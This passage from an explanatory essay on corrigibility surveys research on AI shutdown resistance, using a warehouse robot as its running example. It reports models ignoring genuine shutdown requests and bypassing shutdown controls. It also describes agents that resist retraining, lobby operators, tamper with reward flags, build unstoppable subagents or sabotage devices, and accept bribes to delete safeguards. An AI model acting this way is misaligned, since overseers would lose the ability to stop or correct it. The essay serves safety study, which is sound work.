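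A robot on its charger is like the agent in the instrumental state, because it can easily stay there and delivers nothing while it does. If a learned reward function gave the robot 0.8 points per step for being fully charged and 0.7 for working, it would stay on the charger. It would still have a reason to resist shutdown, because the exemption cancels the penalties for stopping but not the rewards for continuing to run.

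The theorem covers only this one example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems. The theorem also concerns a mistake in the reward function, but a robot could learn the wrong lesson from the exemption even if it were correct in every training episode. The example shows how much damage a learned preference for survival could do, but not how likely a robot is to acquire one.

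### When good behaviour carries over

Evan Ryan Gunter and colleagues prove a more encouraging result in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*. Suppose every policy within ε points of the best in the original setting reaches a safe state, such as shutdown, in fewer than N steps on average. Then every policy within ε/2 points of the best in a sufficiently similar setting reaches a safe state in fewer than N + 1 steps, with one exception described below. Gunter and colleagues measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which compares situations by the rewards and state changes they lead to.

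The depleted robot (c = 1.5) meets the condition if it can switch itself off and the exemption applies. It loses half a point for every step it works, so its best policy is to stop immediately. Any policy within 1 point of the best works for at most two steps on average. In a slightly different warehouse, a policy within half a point of the best could take at most about one step longer.

The charged robot doesn't meet the theorem's condition. It earns 0.7 points per step by working, so its best policies keep it running and there is no good behaviour to preserve. The theorem therefore helps the exemption only where the robot already does better by stopping.

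The exception is a policy that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. Suppose a software update gives the robot a standby mode that earns only 0.01 points more reward than shutdown. The best policy then enters standby and never shuts down. Gunter and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change of this sort can break the guarantee.

The paper's other main theorem covers language models, treated as fixed functions from a numerical representation of the input to an output. A small change in the input can change the output only by a limited amount, so the theorem limits how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as inputs move away from those tested. This requires no knowledge of the agent's reward, but the guarantee weakens with distance, and an unfamiliar kind of stop may be far from any tested input.

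The main worry about the exemption is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. The theorem about near-optimal policies requires knowing the reward that the agent pursues, and Gunter and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation.

### Evidence from language models

There is no experiment on a homeostatic agent to go by, so the closest evidence comes from language models, which have no battery, drive or survival penalty. These experiments can show whether a habit of complying with shutdown carries over to new tasks and new wording, but not whether a robot would apply a survival penalty to stops that should be exempt. In the warehouse example, they are relevant to how the robot responds to losing 7 points of unfinished work, but not to the 20-point penalty.

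The wording of the instruction to comply with shutdown made a large difference in the maths-problem study by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. According to Thorstad, Grok 4's resistance fell only from 72% to 67% when the instruction said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when the instruction was given priority over all others.

Thorstad objects that this is a single study of a single task, that no shutdown in it would have prevented harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophe from the study. But for the exemption, the variation in compliance matters more than the average, because it suggests that compliance can depend on details of a request that a designer would consider unimportant.

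In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated the cause. They built a similar task for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of shutdown | 7% |
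| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run with the clarified instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted because they had two conflicting instructions and it was unclear which took priority. They don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in Palisade's version of the task. Even 1,000 compliant runs don't rule out rare failures, since a model that resisted 0.3% of the time would still comply in all 1,000 about one time in twenty.

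A reader objected that the models had still reasoned that shutdown would stop them from finishing, and that an explicit instruction had merely outweighed this reasoning. Developers can't write such an instruction for every way an agent might protect its goal. One of the investigators replied that the results don't require a general drive for self-preservation, only a model trying to finish its current task. A homeostatic robot would leave less room for this dispute, because its designer has deliberately rewarded survival.

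### Recognising a genuine request

In October 2026, Param Biyani and colleagues tested a wider range of situations with *ShutdownMod*, a method for inserting a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and observing what a model does next. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six different requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could use a tool to check whether a request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. This tool has much the same purpose as the flag that the exemption's code uses to identify who caused a stop.

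The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (a set of software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded conversations with developers). A low failure rate in one collection did not reliably predict a low rate in another. For example, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench Verified but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the tests delivered the request.

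Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a further experiment they hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read during their work, where the correct response was to carry on. On Terminal-Bench 2, the results were:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with check | Ignored a genuine request, without check | Stopped for a false request, without check |
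|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When models could not check where a stop request came from, those that rarely ignored genuine requests also tended to stop for false ones. A homeostatic robot faces the same trade-off when it must decide whether to treat an unfamiliar stop as human-initiated or accidental.

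Models also sometimes failed to comply when a reliable signature showed that the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed this. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. On SWE-bench Verified, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, though the other two collections didn't show this pattern. The warehouse robot earns a reward at every step, so it has less reward left to lose as its shift runs out. If it instead earned all 7 points by completing a pallet on the last step, it would still have 7 points to lose just before the end.

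The models may also have recognised the tests. Two other language models rated how likely the transcripts were to be evaluations. The average scores were 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for SWE-chat, which scored about the same as transcripts of ordinary use. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the low rates on the first two collections could underestimate the rates in ordinary use.

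*ShutdownMod* also measures only what a model does after a shutdown request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The warehouse robot's incentive is to prevent the button press, so the test misses much of the behavior that matters.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to testing prevention. The researchers gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that most versions of the task prohibited. In some tasks the shortcut meant bypassing a control that would shut down a machine or a training run. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure could not succeed. Telling the models that success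 was critical had no comparable effect. So an agent that behaves well when it has an acceptable way to finish a task may behave differently when it has none, and a designer could easily leave such cases out of training.

Another approach is to correct a model while it runs. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, trained a detector to recognise shutdown situations from a small model's internal activity. When the detector fired and the model favoured continuing to run, the program adjusted that activity to steer it towards stopping. In two test sets with kinds of scenario absent from training, the detector recognised 34 of 40 and 72 of 96 shutdown situations. In the second set, the adjustment changed only 2 of the 84 answers it could have changed. A designer could use such a detector to extend the exemption to unfamiliar shutdowns,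 but it missed a quarter of those in the second set.

### Preferences between runs of the same length

The exemption requires a robot to learn who caused a stop. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents on something simpler, the length of their runs. The agent would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The warehouse robot would prefer a ten-step shift in which it moved more crates to a ten-step shift in which it moved fewer. It would have no preference between a three-step shift and a ten-step shift, however many crates it moved in each. Preference here refers to behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

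Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent follows a rule he calls Neutrality+. Let X and Y be two options that leave the same set of run lengths possible, and let u(X | l) be the utility the agent expects from X if its run has length l. The agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where the sum runs over the possible lengths. The probability of each length doesn't appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

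Suppose the charged robot will either shut down early in its shift or work to the end, and the 20-point survival penalty still applies. It can give up 1 point to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Early shutdown | Full shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | −20 | 7 | −13 |
| Give up 1 point to make a press less likely | −20 | 6 | −14 |

The robot leaves the switch alone. The survival penalty appears in both rows and cancels out, so a robot that followed this rule would not need the exemption. It would also take more care with its crates than a compensated robot. With the exemption in place, carrying them high gives 7.1 for a full shift and −10 for an early shutdown, a sum of −2.9. Carrying them low gives a sum of 7, so the robot carries them low.

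The rule doesn't cover an option that rules out an early shutdown altogether, because the two options then no longer allow the same lengths.

To train such agents, Thornley and his collaborators place an agent in the same small world many times without letting it remember its earlier runs. For collecting a coin of value c, it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a number below 1, i is the number of runs so far, including the present one, and k is the number of possible lengths. The number of times the agent has already chosen its present length is a, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and three of the first four runs were long. On the fifth run, a long run multiplies the reward by 0.9 and a short one by about 1.11. The agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, so its best strategy is to choose between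 them at random and then collect the most valuable coins it can reach.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this method on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Each world contained a button that delayed shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press it almost every time, while agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time. The researchers tested each agent in the world where it had trained, so the experiment didn't measure whether the behavior transfers to new worlds.

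### How far did neutrality carry over?

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly in their follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained neural-network agents on 976 small grid worlds and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of a training world. They also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of a similar choice and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

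Each agent received two scores, usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality measures how random the agent's choice of run length is. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time.

| Agent and reward | Usefulness on new tasks | Neutrality on new tasks |
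|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, same-length | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, same-length | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model, ordinary | 1.000 | 0 |
| Language model, same-length | 1.000 | 0.966 |

PPO belongs to the same family of algorithms as A2C. Much of the neutrality carried over to new worlds without making the agents less useful. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training worlds too closely. But an agent that chose one length 79% of the time in every world would also have a neutrality of 0.75, so that score is further from an even choice than it may sound.

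The language model came closer to an even choice, but its test was easier. The test descriptions differed from the training descriptions mainly in coin values, which ranged from 30 to 55 instead of 1 to 25.

A further test was more relevant to shutdown. In 100 prompts, the language model chose whether to influence a human overseer. Doing so reduced oversight but gave a higher expected reward, while leaving oversight in place gave more reward for a given length of run. The model with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the model with the same-length reward.

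This is a large reduction, but it falls well short of what Thornley's theory predicts. An agent that followed Neutrality+ would always choose the option with more reward for a given length, so it would almost never influence the overseer. A rate of 47% is about what random choice would produce, so the model may have learned to choose at random whenever a prompt resembled its training, without learning to disregard the chance of shutdown. Cullen and colleagues leave direct tests of Neutrality+ to future work.

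Thornley expects a lack of preference about run length to generalise better than most goals, because the condition is simple and a program can easily measure how long a run lasted. The same reasoning counts against the exemption, which depends on the harder distinction between a stop that a human caused and one that happened with a human nearby. Nobody has trained comparable agents with each approach to test whether this matters.

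A fairly simple experiment could test whether a homeostatic robot prevents a human stop out of a habit of self-preservation or to avoid losing unfinished work. The designer would train the charged robot with several kinds of human stop, hold back other kinds for testing, and let the robot prevent an unfamiliar stop by giving up 15 points. A robot that had learned the exemption in full would gain only 7 points by preventing the stop, less than the 15 it would give up, so it would allow the stop. A robot that had learned the exemption only for familiar stops would gain 27 points and would prevent it. The designer would have to turn learning off during the test, or the robot could learn from the first few stops that the new kind is also exempt.

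## Would an agent that can rewrite itself keep the exemption?

An agent that can rewrite itself may keep the exemption and still stop obeying its off switch, because the exemption only changes how the agent scores a shutdown. It could edit its own code or start a subagent that has no switch. People could also remove the exemption by copying or retraining the agent, whatever the agent prefers.

### Deleting the corrective reward

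Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that the corrective reward for a change of goal is unstable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. Suppose the warehouse robot has a charge of 60 and its operator is about to lower its set point from 80 to 50. As before, the new set point is worth 10 and the corrective reward is 9, for a total of 19. If the robot first edits itself to ignore the change and keep charging to 80, that behaviour is worth −19 under the new set point, because every step takes the robot further from its target. The corrective reward rises to 38, and the total is still 19. The corrective reward cancels whatever the robot earns after the change, so the total doesn't depend on how the robot behaves then.

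Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than the full amount:

C = V\*(R) − (1 − ε) · V(R′, π)

The robot's total is then V\*(R) + ε · V(R′, π), which leaves it a small share of its reward under the new goal. With ε = 0.01, the totals are:

| After the change, the robot | Value under the new set point | Total, original term | Total, adjusted term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets its battery run down to 50 | 10 | 19 | 19.1 |
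| Keeps charging to 80 | −19 | 19 | 18.81 |

The robot now does 0.29 points better by adopting its new goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke claim only that the adjusted term would be more stable and that the agent would probably still behave as intended. The adjustment brings back a little of the incentive that the term was meant to remove. A set point of 100 is worth 34.4 to the robot, so it would give up as much as 0.24 points to have its set point raised instead of lowered. Raising ε to 0.1 makes the robot's preference for its new goal ten times as strong, but it also makes the robot willing to give up ten times as much to influence which goal it gets.

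### Three ways to judge an edit

Whether an agent wants to edit itself depends on how it values its own future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied an agent that can replace its policy or its utility function at any step. They compared three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Attitude to editing itself |
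|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy or its edited one | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its edited policy | Avoids harmful edits |

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" gives the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1, the maximum, in every situation. A hedonistic agent uses the command, because no other plan can have higher utility. After that it only needs to stop anyone from restoring the old function. A realistic agent doesn't use the command, because it would then no longer try to win at chess. An ignorant agent doesn't recognise that an edit will change what it does later, so it could damage itself by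 accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless edits. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The new proof doesn't rely on a penalty for self-modification, which might also discourage useful edits such as speeding up the agent's code. It assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do.

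A hedonistic robot could easily exploit the exemption by rewriting it to apply even when no human had intervened. Ten steps of work would then be worth 10 points, instead of 7 for the charged robot (c = 0.3) or −5 for the depleted one (c = 1.5). The robot would also have no reason to recharge before its battery ran flat.

A realistic robot would reject this edit, because its present reward still penalises a flat battery. But it might tamper with the signal that sets the flag. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out an agent changing the input to its utility function, for example by altering the chess program so that it reports a win. If the robot jammed the flag on, it would get the 10 points even under its present reward function, so the designer would have to protect the flag separately.

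### When would the robot drop the exemption?

A realistic robot usually has no reason to remove the exemption from its reward. Suppose an operator is about to switch off the charged robot, and evading the operator would take nine steps. With the exemption, the robot accepts shutdown and gets 0. If it had restored the survival penalty, its later self would evade the operator and end the shift with −2, as measured by the present reward. The robot would prefer to stay on, but an edited self that penalized shutdown more would give up too much work to avoid it.

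This argument assumes that people don't react to the edit. The proof by Everitt and colleagues makes a similar assumption, that what the agent observes doesn't depend on its self-modifications. But operators might well react, and if a robot without the exemption is more trouble to switch off, they may try less often. Suppose the chance of a shutdown at the start of the shift falls from 50% to 10%. Removing the exemption is then worth as much as tampering with the button to get the same reduction. Judged by the present reward, and ignoring any effort spent on evasion, the charged robot gains 2.8 points and the depleted robot loses 2. If operators instead took difficult robots out of service, the charged robot would have a reason to keep the exemption.

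A more direct edit is to delete the code that obeys the switch, which a robot can do without touching the exemption. If a press is certain, the charged robot gains 7 points from this edit and the depleted robot loses 5. With exact compensation, neither robot gains anything by deleting that code, but neither has a reason to protect it from damage.

Everitt and colleagues note that realistic agents may also turn off their own exploration, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. This would matter for a robot that is still learning, because its compensation is based on estimates that depend on seeing what happens in situations it rarely follows to the end.

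### Subagents that ignore the switch

In *Human Control*, an agent counts as shut down only if its subagents have stopped too. Utility indifference therefore works only if every plan the agent might favour leaves it able to stop its subagents. If the agent has started a subagent that nobody can stop, it can no longer fully obey a shutdown request. Carey and Everitt warn that an indifferent agent may start such a subagent because it doesn't prepare for shutdown.

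Suppose the charged robot can start a route-planning program that would earn it 1 extra point over the shift. Giving the program a stop command would reduce that gain by 0.2 points. The designer penalizes the robot 10 points if the program is still running after someone switches the robot off, and there is a 50% chance of a shutdown at the start of the shift.

| Expected total | Program with a stop command | Program without one |
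|---|---|---|
| Compensated robot | 7.8 | 8 |
| Exempt robot | 3.9 | −1 |

The compensated robot leaves out the stop command because its compensation offsets any penalty the designer sets, however large. The exempt robot includes the command, but without a penalty it would leave the command out too, because it would expect 4 points without the command and 3.9 with it. Causal indifference avoids the problem by giving weight to an imagined shutdown.

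The exempt robot has a stronger reason to build an unstoppable subagent if its reward counts work done after it has been switched off. If a second machine could carry on in its place and earn it 5 points, the robot would give up almost 5 points to make sure that nobody could stop that machine. A compensated robot wouldn't give up anything for this, because its compensation subtracts whatever it expects to receive after shutdown. A designer can remove the exempt robot's incentive by ending its reward at shutdown.

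A comment on Pihlakas's post about homeostatic goals raised a related objection, that a mildly motivated agent may build a strongly motivated helper. A robot whose goal is to move exactly 100 crates might start a helper with the simpler instruction to move as many as possible. Bounded goals offer some protection. If the robot's penalty is the square of its distance from the target, it loses 100 points when the helper moves 110 crates, so it has a reason to limit the helper if it foresees the overshoot. But if the robot's reward ends at shutdown, crates the helper moves afterward don't affect its score, and the robot has no reason to make sure that the helper stops when it does.

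### Protecting the shutdown reward

Holtman tried to design an agent that would preserve its own shutdown behaviour. In his simulated car factory, the reward function is part of the world, so the agent or something else can change it. The agent judges such changes by its current reward function, as the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues do.

In the simulations, an agent chose which edits to accept. It was indifferent to an edit that would make petrol cars worth 0.5 points instead of −2 after the button press, because it would still build electric cars, which were worth 1. It refused edits that would make petrol cars worth 1 or more, because its later self might then build them.

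Holtman also tested whether the agent would delete its compensating reward in exchange for a bribe of free petrol cars. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied people to press the button later. Here the deletion did lower the outcome's value under the original reward function, because lobbying used up a tenth of the factory's production at each step and that function still counted those cars.

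Adding a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raised the necessary bribe to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a penalty this large might lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from unlikely dangers such as meteorites. Someone could also extort two cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function, even if the threat was not very believable.

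Compensation still didn't give the agent a reason to maintain equipment it would need only after the press, so Holtman added a second term, a penalty. Before the press, the agent loses 10,000 points at any step where an agent with only the shutdown reward could no longer earn a total of at least 5. The same penalty applies in the imagined future used to calculate compensation, so the agent can't avoid it by changing when the button is pressed.

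He tested this term in two situations. In one, a fault would disable electric-car production after the press, and the agent could prevent this by giving up one car in advance. In the other, the agent could build a second petrol-car line, run by a subagent that either could or could not be stopped. Both kinds of subagent took the same resources to build.

| Agent | Prevents the fault? | Subagent it builds |
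|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | Stoppable |
| Compensation only | No | Either kind |
| Compensation and second term | Yes | Stoppable |

The uncorrected agent does well in this table because it prepares for the button press, but it also lobbies to delay the press. The second term restores the preparation without giving the agent a reason to lobby. A similar term might lead the warehouse robot to tighten the loose contact in its switch, if the designer's shutdown reward depended on the switch working.

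The design still has loopholes. Suppose a subagent makes petrol engines instead of whole cars. The shutdown reward counts only finished cars, so the agent has no direct reason to make this subagent stoppable. Holtman expects that advanced agents would usually try to keep control of their subagents so they could reassign them. He also suggests making stoppable components cheaper to buy. A rule that required every subagent to stop would have to define what counts as a subagent. He gives the example of a hobby club whose human members enjoy building petrol engines and receive a subsidy from the agent. The agent could withdraw the subsidy after a shutdown request, but it is unclear whether the agent should also disband the club.

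Holtman found another loophole while trying to prove that the design worked. The compensation formula subtracts what an agent with only the shutdown reward could earn from the current state. The agent can lower this figure by building a device that inspects its reward function and sabotages electric-car production if it finds only the shutdown reward. The real agent's reward function contains more than that, so the device does damage only in the imagined factory used to calculate the figure. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the increased compensation sooner. Holtman's repair keeps the real reward function in place when calculating the imagined future, so the device is never triggered.

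His proof for the repaired agent assumes that preserving its reward function is always among the agent's best available actions. No design can guarantee this in a world with an unstoppable weasel that chews through the agent's wiring, to use Holtman's example. The simulated agent also started with an exact model of its world. Holtman argues that the method extends to learning agents whose model of the world is sufficiently consistent, but the simulations didn't test this.

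### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach. The agent has five separate utilities, listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. **Deference:** the agent waits for human approval before it acts.
2. **Switch access:** the agent doesn't change the chance that its off switch will work.
3. **Truthfulness:** everything the agent tells the human is true.
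4. **Low impact:** the agent's action leaves a range of other goals about as achievable as before.
5. **Task reward:** the agent does its ordinary work.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh safety. Suppose the warehouse robot's task reward lies between −20 and 20, a range wide enough to include the full survival penalty. Weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions if any irreversible action incurs the whole low-impact penalty. Acting without approval changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 166 points. Lying could change the sum by at most 84 points, the low-impact term by 41 and the task reward by 40, a total of 165. The robot therefore waits for approval whatever it expects to gain from continuing, and it doesn't need an exemption from the survival penalty.

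Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact low. Within those constraints, it does its task as well as possible. If the agent has learned its utilities imperfectly, the chance of failure grows at most in proportion to the error. With the weights above, a combined error of 0.03 points allows a failure rate of up to 7%. Larger gaps between the weights would lower this limit.

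This protection requires a lot of supervision. An operator would have to approve all ten of the robot's steps, and approval is useful only if the operator can recognise a bad step.

The guarantee for longer tasks has a much stricter condition. The safety margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task reward. Given the required order of the weights, this is possible only if γ is below about 0.09, so a reward one step away counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one. In the earlier example, the depleted robot would recharge only if γ were above about 0.4, so the proof doesn't cover any robot that would recharge in that situation.

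Nayebi defines the action that creates a subagent so that each one inherits the same five utilities. The rule could work well if the only way to start a subagent is through a program that enforces it. It doesn't protect against a subagent that the robot starts some other way, such as by persuading a person to run a script.

### Copies and retraining by other people

An agent's own preferences matter less when someone else makes the change. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct its utility function, though they don't model this case.

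Retraining can be worse for the warehouse robot than shutdown. Suppose an operator retrains it to count stock, it stops moving crates, and the exemption applies only at the moment of the change. The robot would keep running with the same low charge. Under its old reward, the charged robot's total would fall from 7 to −3 and the depleted robot's from −5 to −15. Both lose 10 points, so even the depleted robot, which gains from being switched off, has a reason to resist retraining. Holtman suggests that the reward after a button press should encourage the agent to accept authorised updates quickly, instead of requiring a complete shutdown. The update could then specify how the agent should stop a particular activity.

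Copying the robot's software to another machine can accidentally remove the exemption. If the new machine's switch doesn't set the flag, the program will treat every human shutdown as a breakdown. If the copy continues to learn, the charged robot's advantage from preventing shutdown will rise from 7 points to 27. Engineers can catch this error by pressing the switch on each new machine and checking that the reward log shows no penalty.

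There is no general test for whether somebody has made an agent unsafe. Nayebi proves this using the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish running, which no program can solve in every case. For any program P, someone could build an agent that runs P, does nothing while P is running, and resists shutdown if P finishes. A test that always correctly determined whether an agent would ever resist shutdown would therefore solve the halting problem. The result applies to arbitrary agents over unlimited time, so it doesn't prevent engineers from proving that a particular, simpler design is safe.

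Nayebi also shows that checking becomes manageable if the inspector fixes a limited number of steps in advance. The inspector could confirm that an agent was safe for that many steps without seeing its code. But a copied robot that behaved well for one ten-step shift and resisted shutdown during the next would pass a ten-step check.
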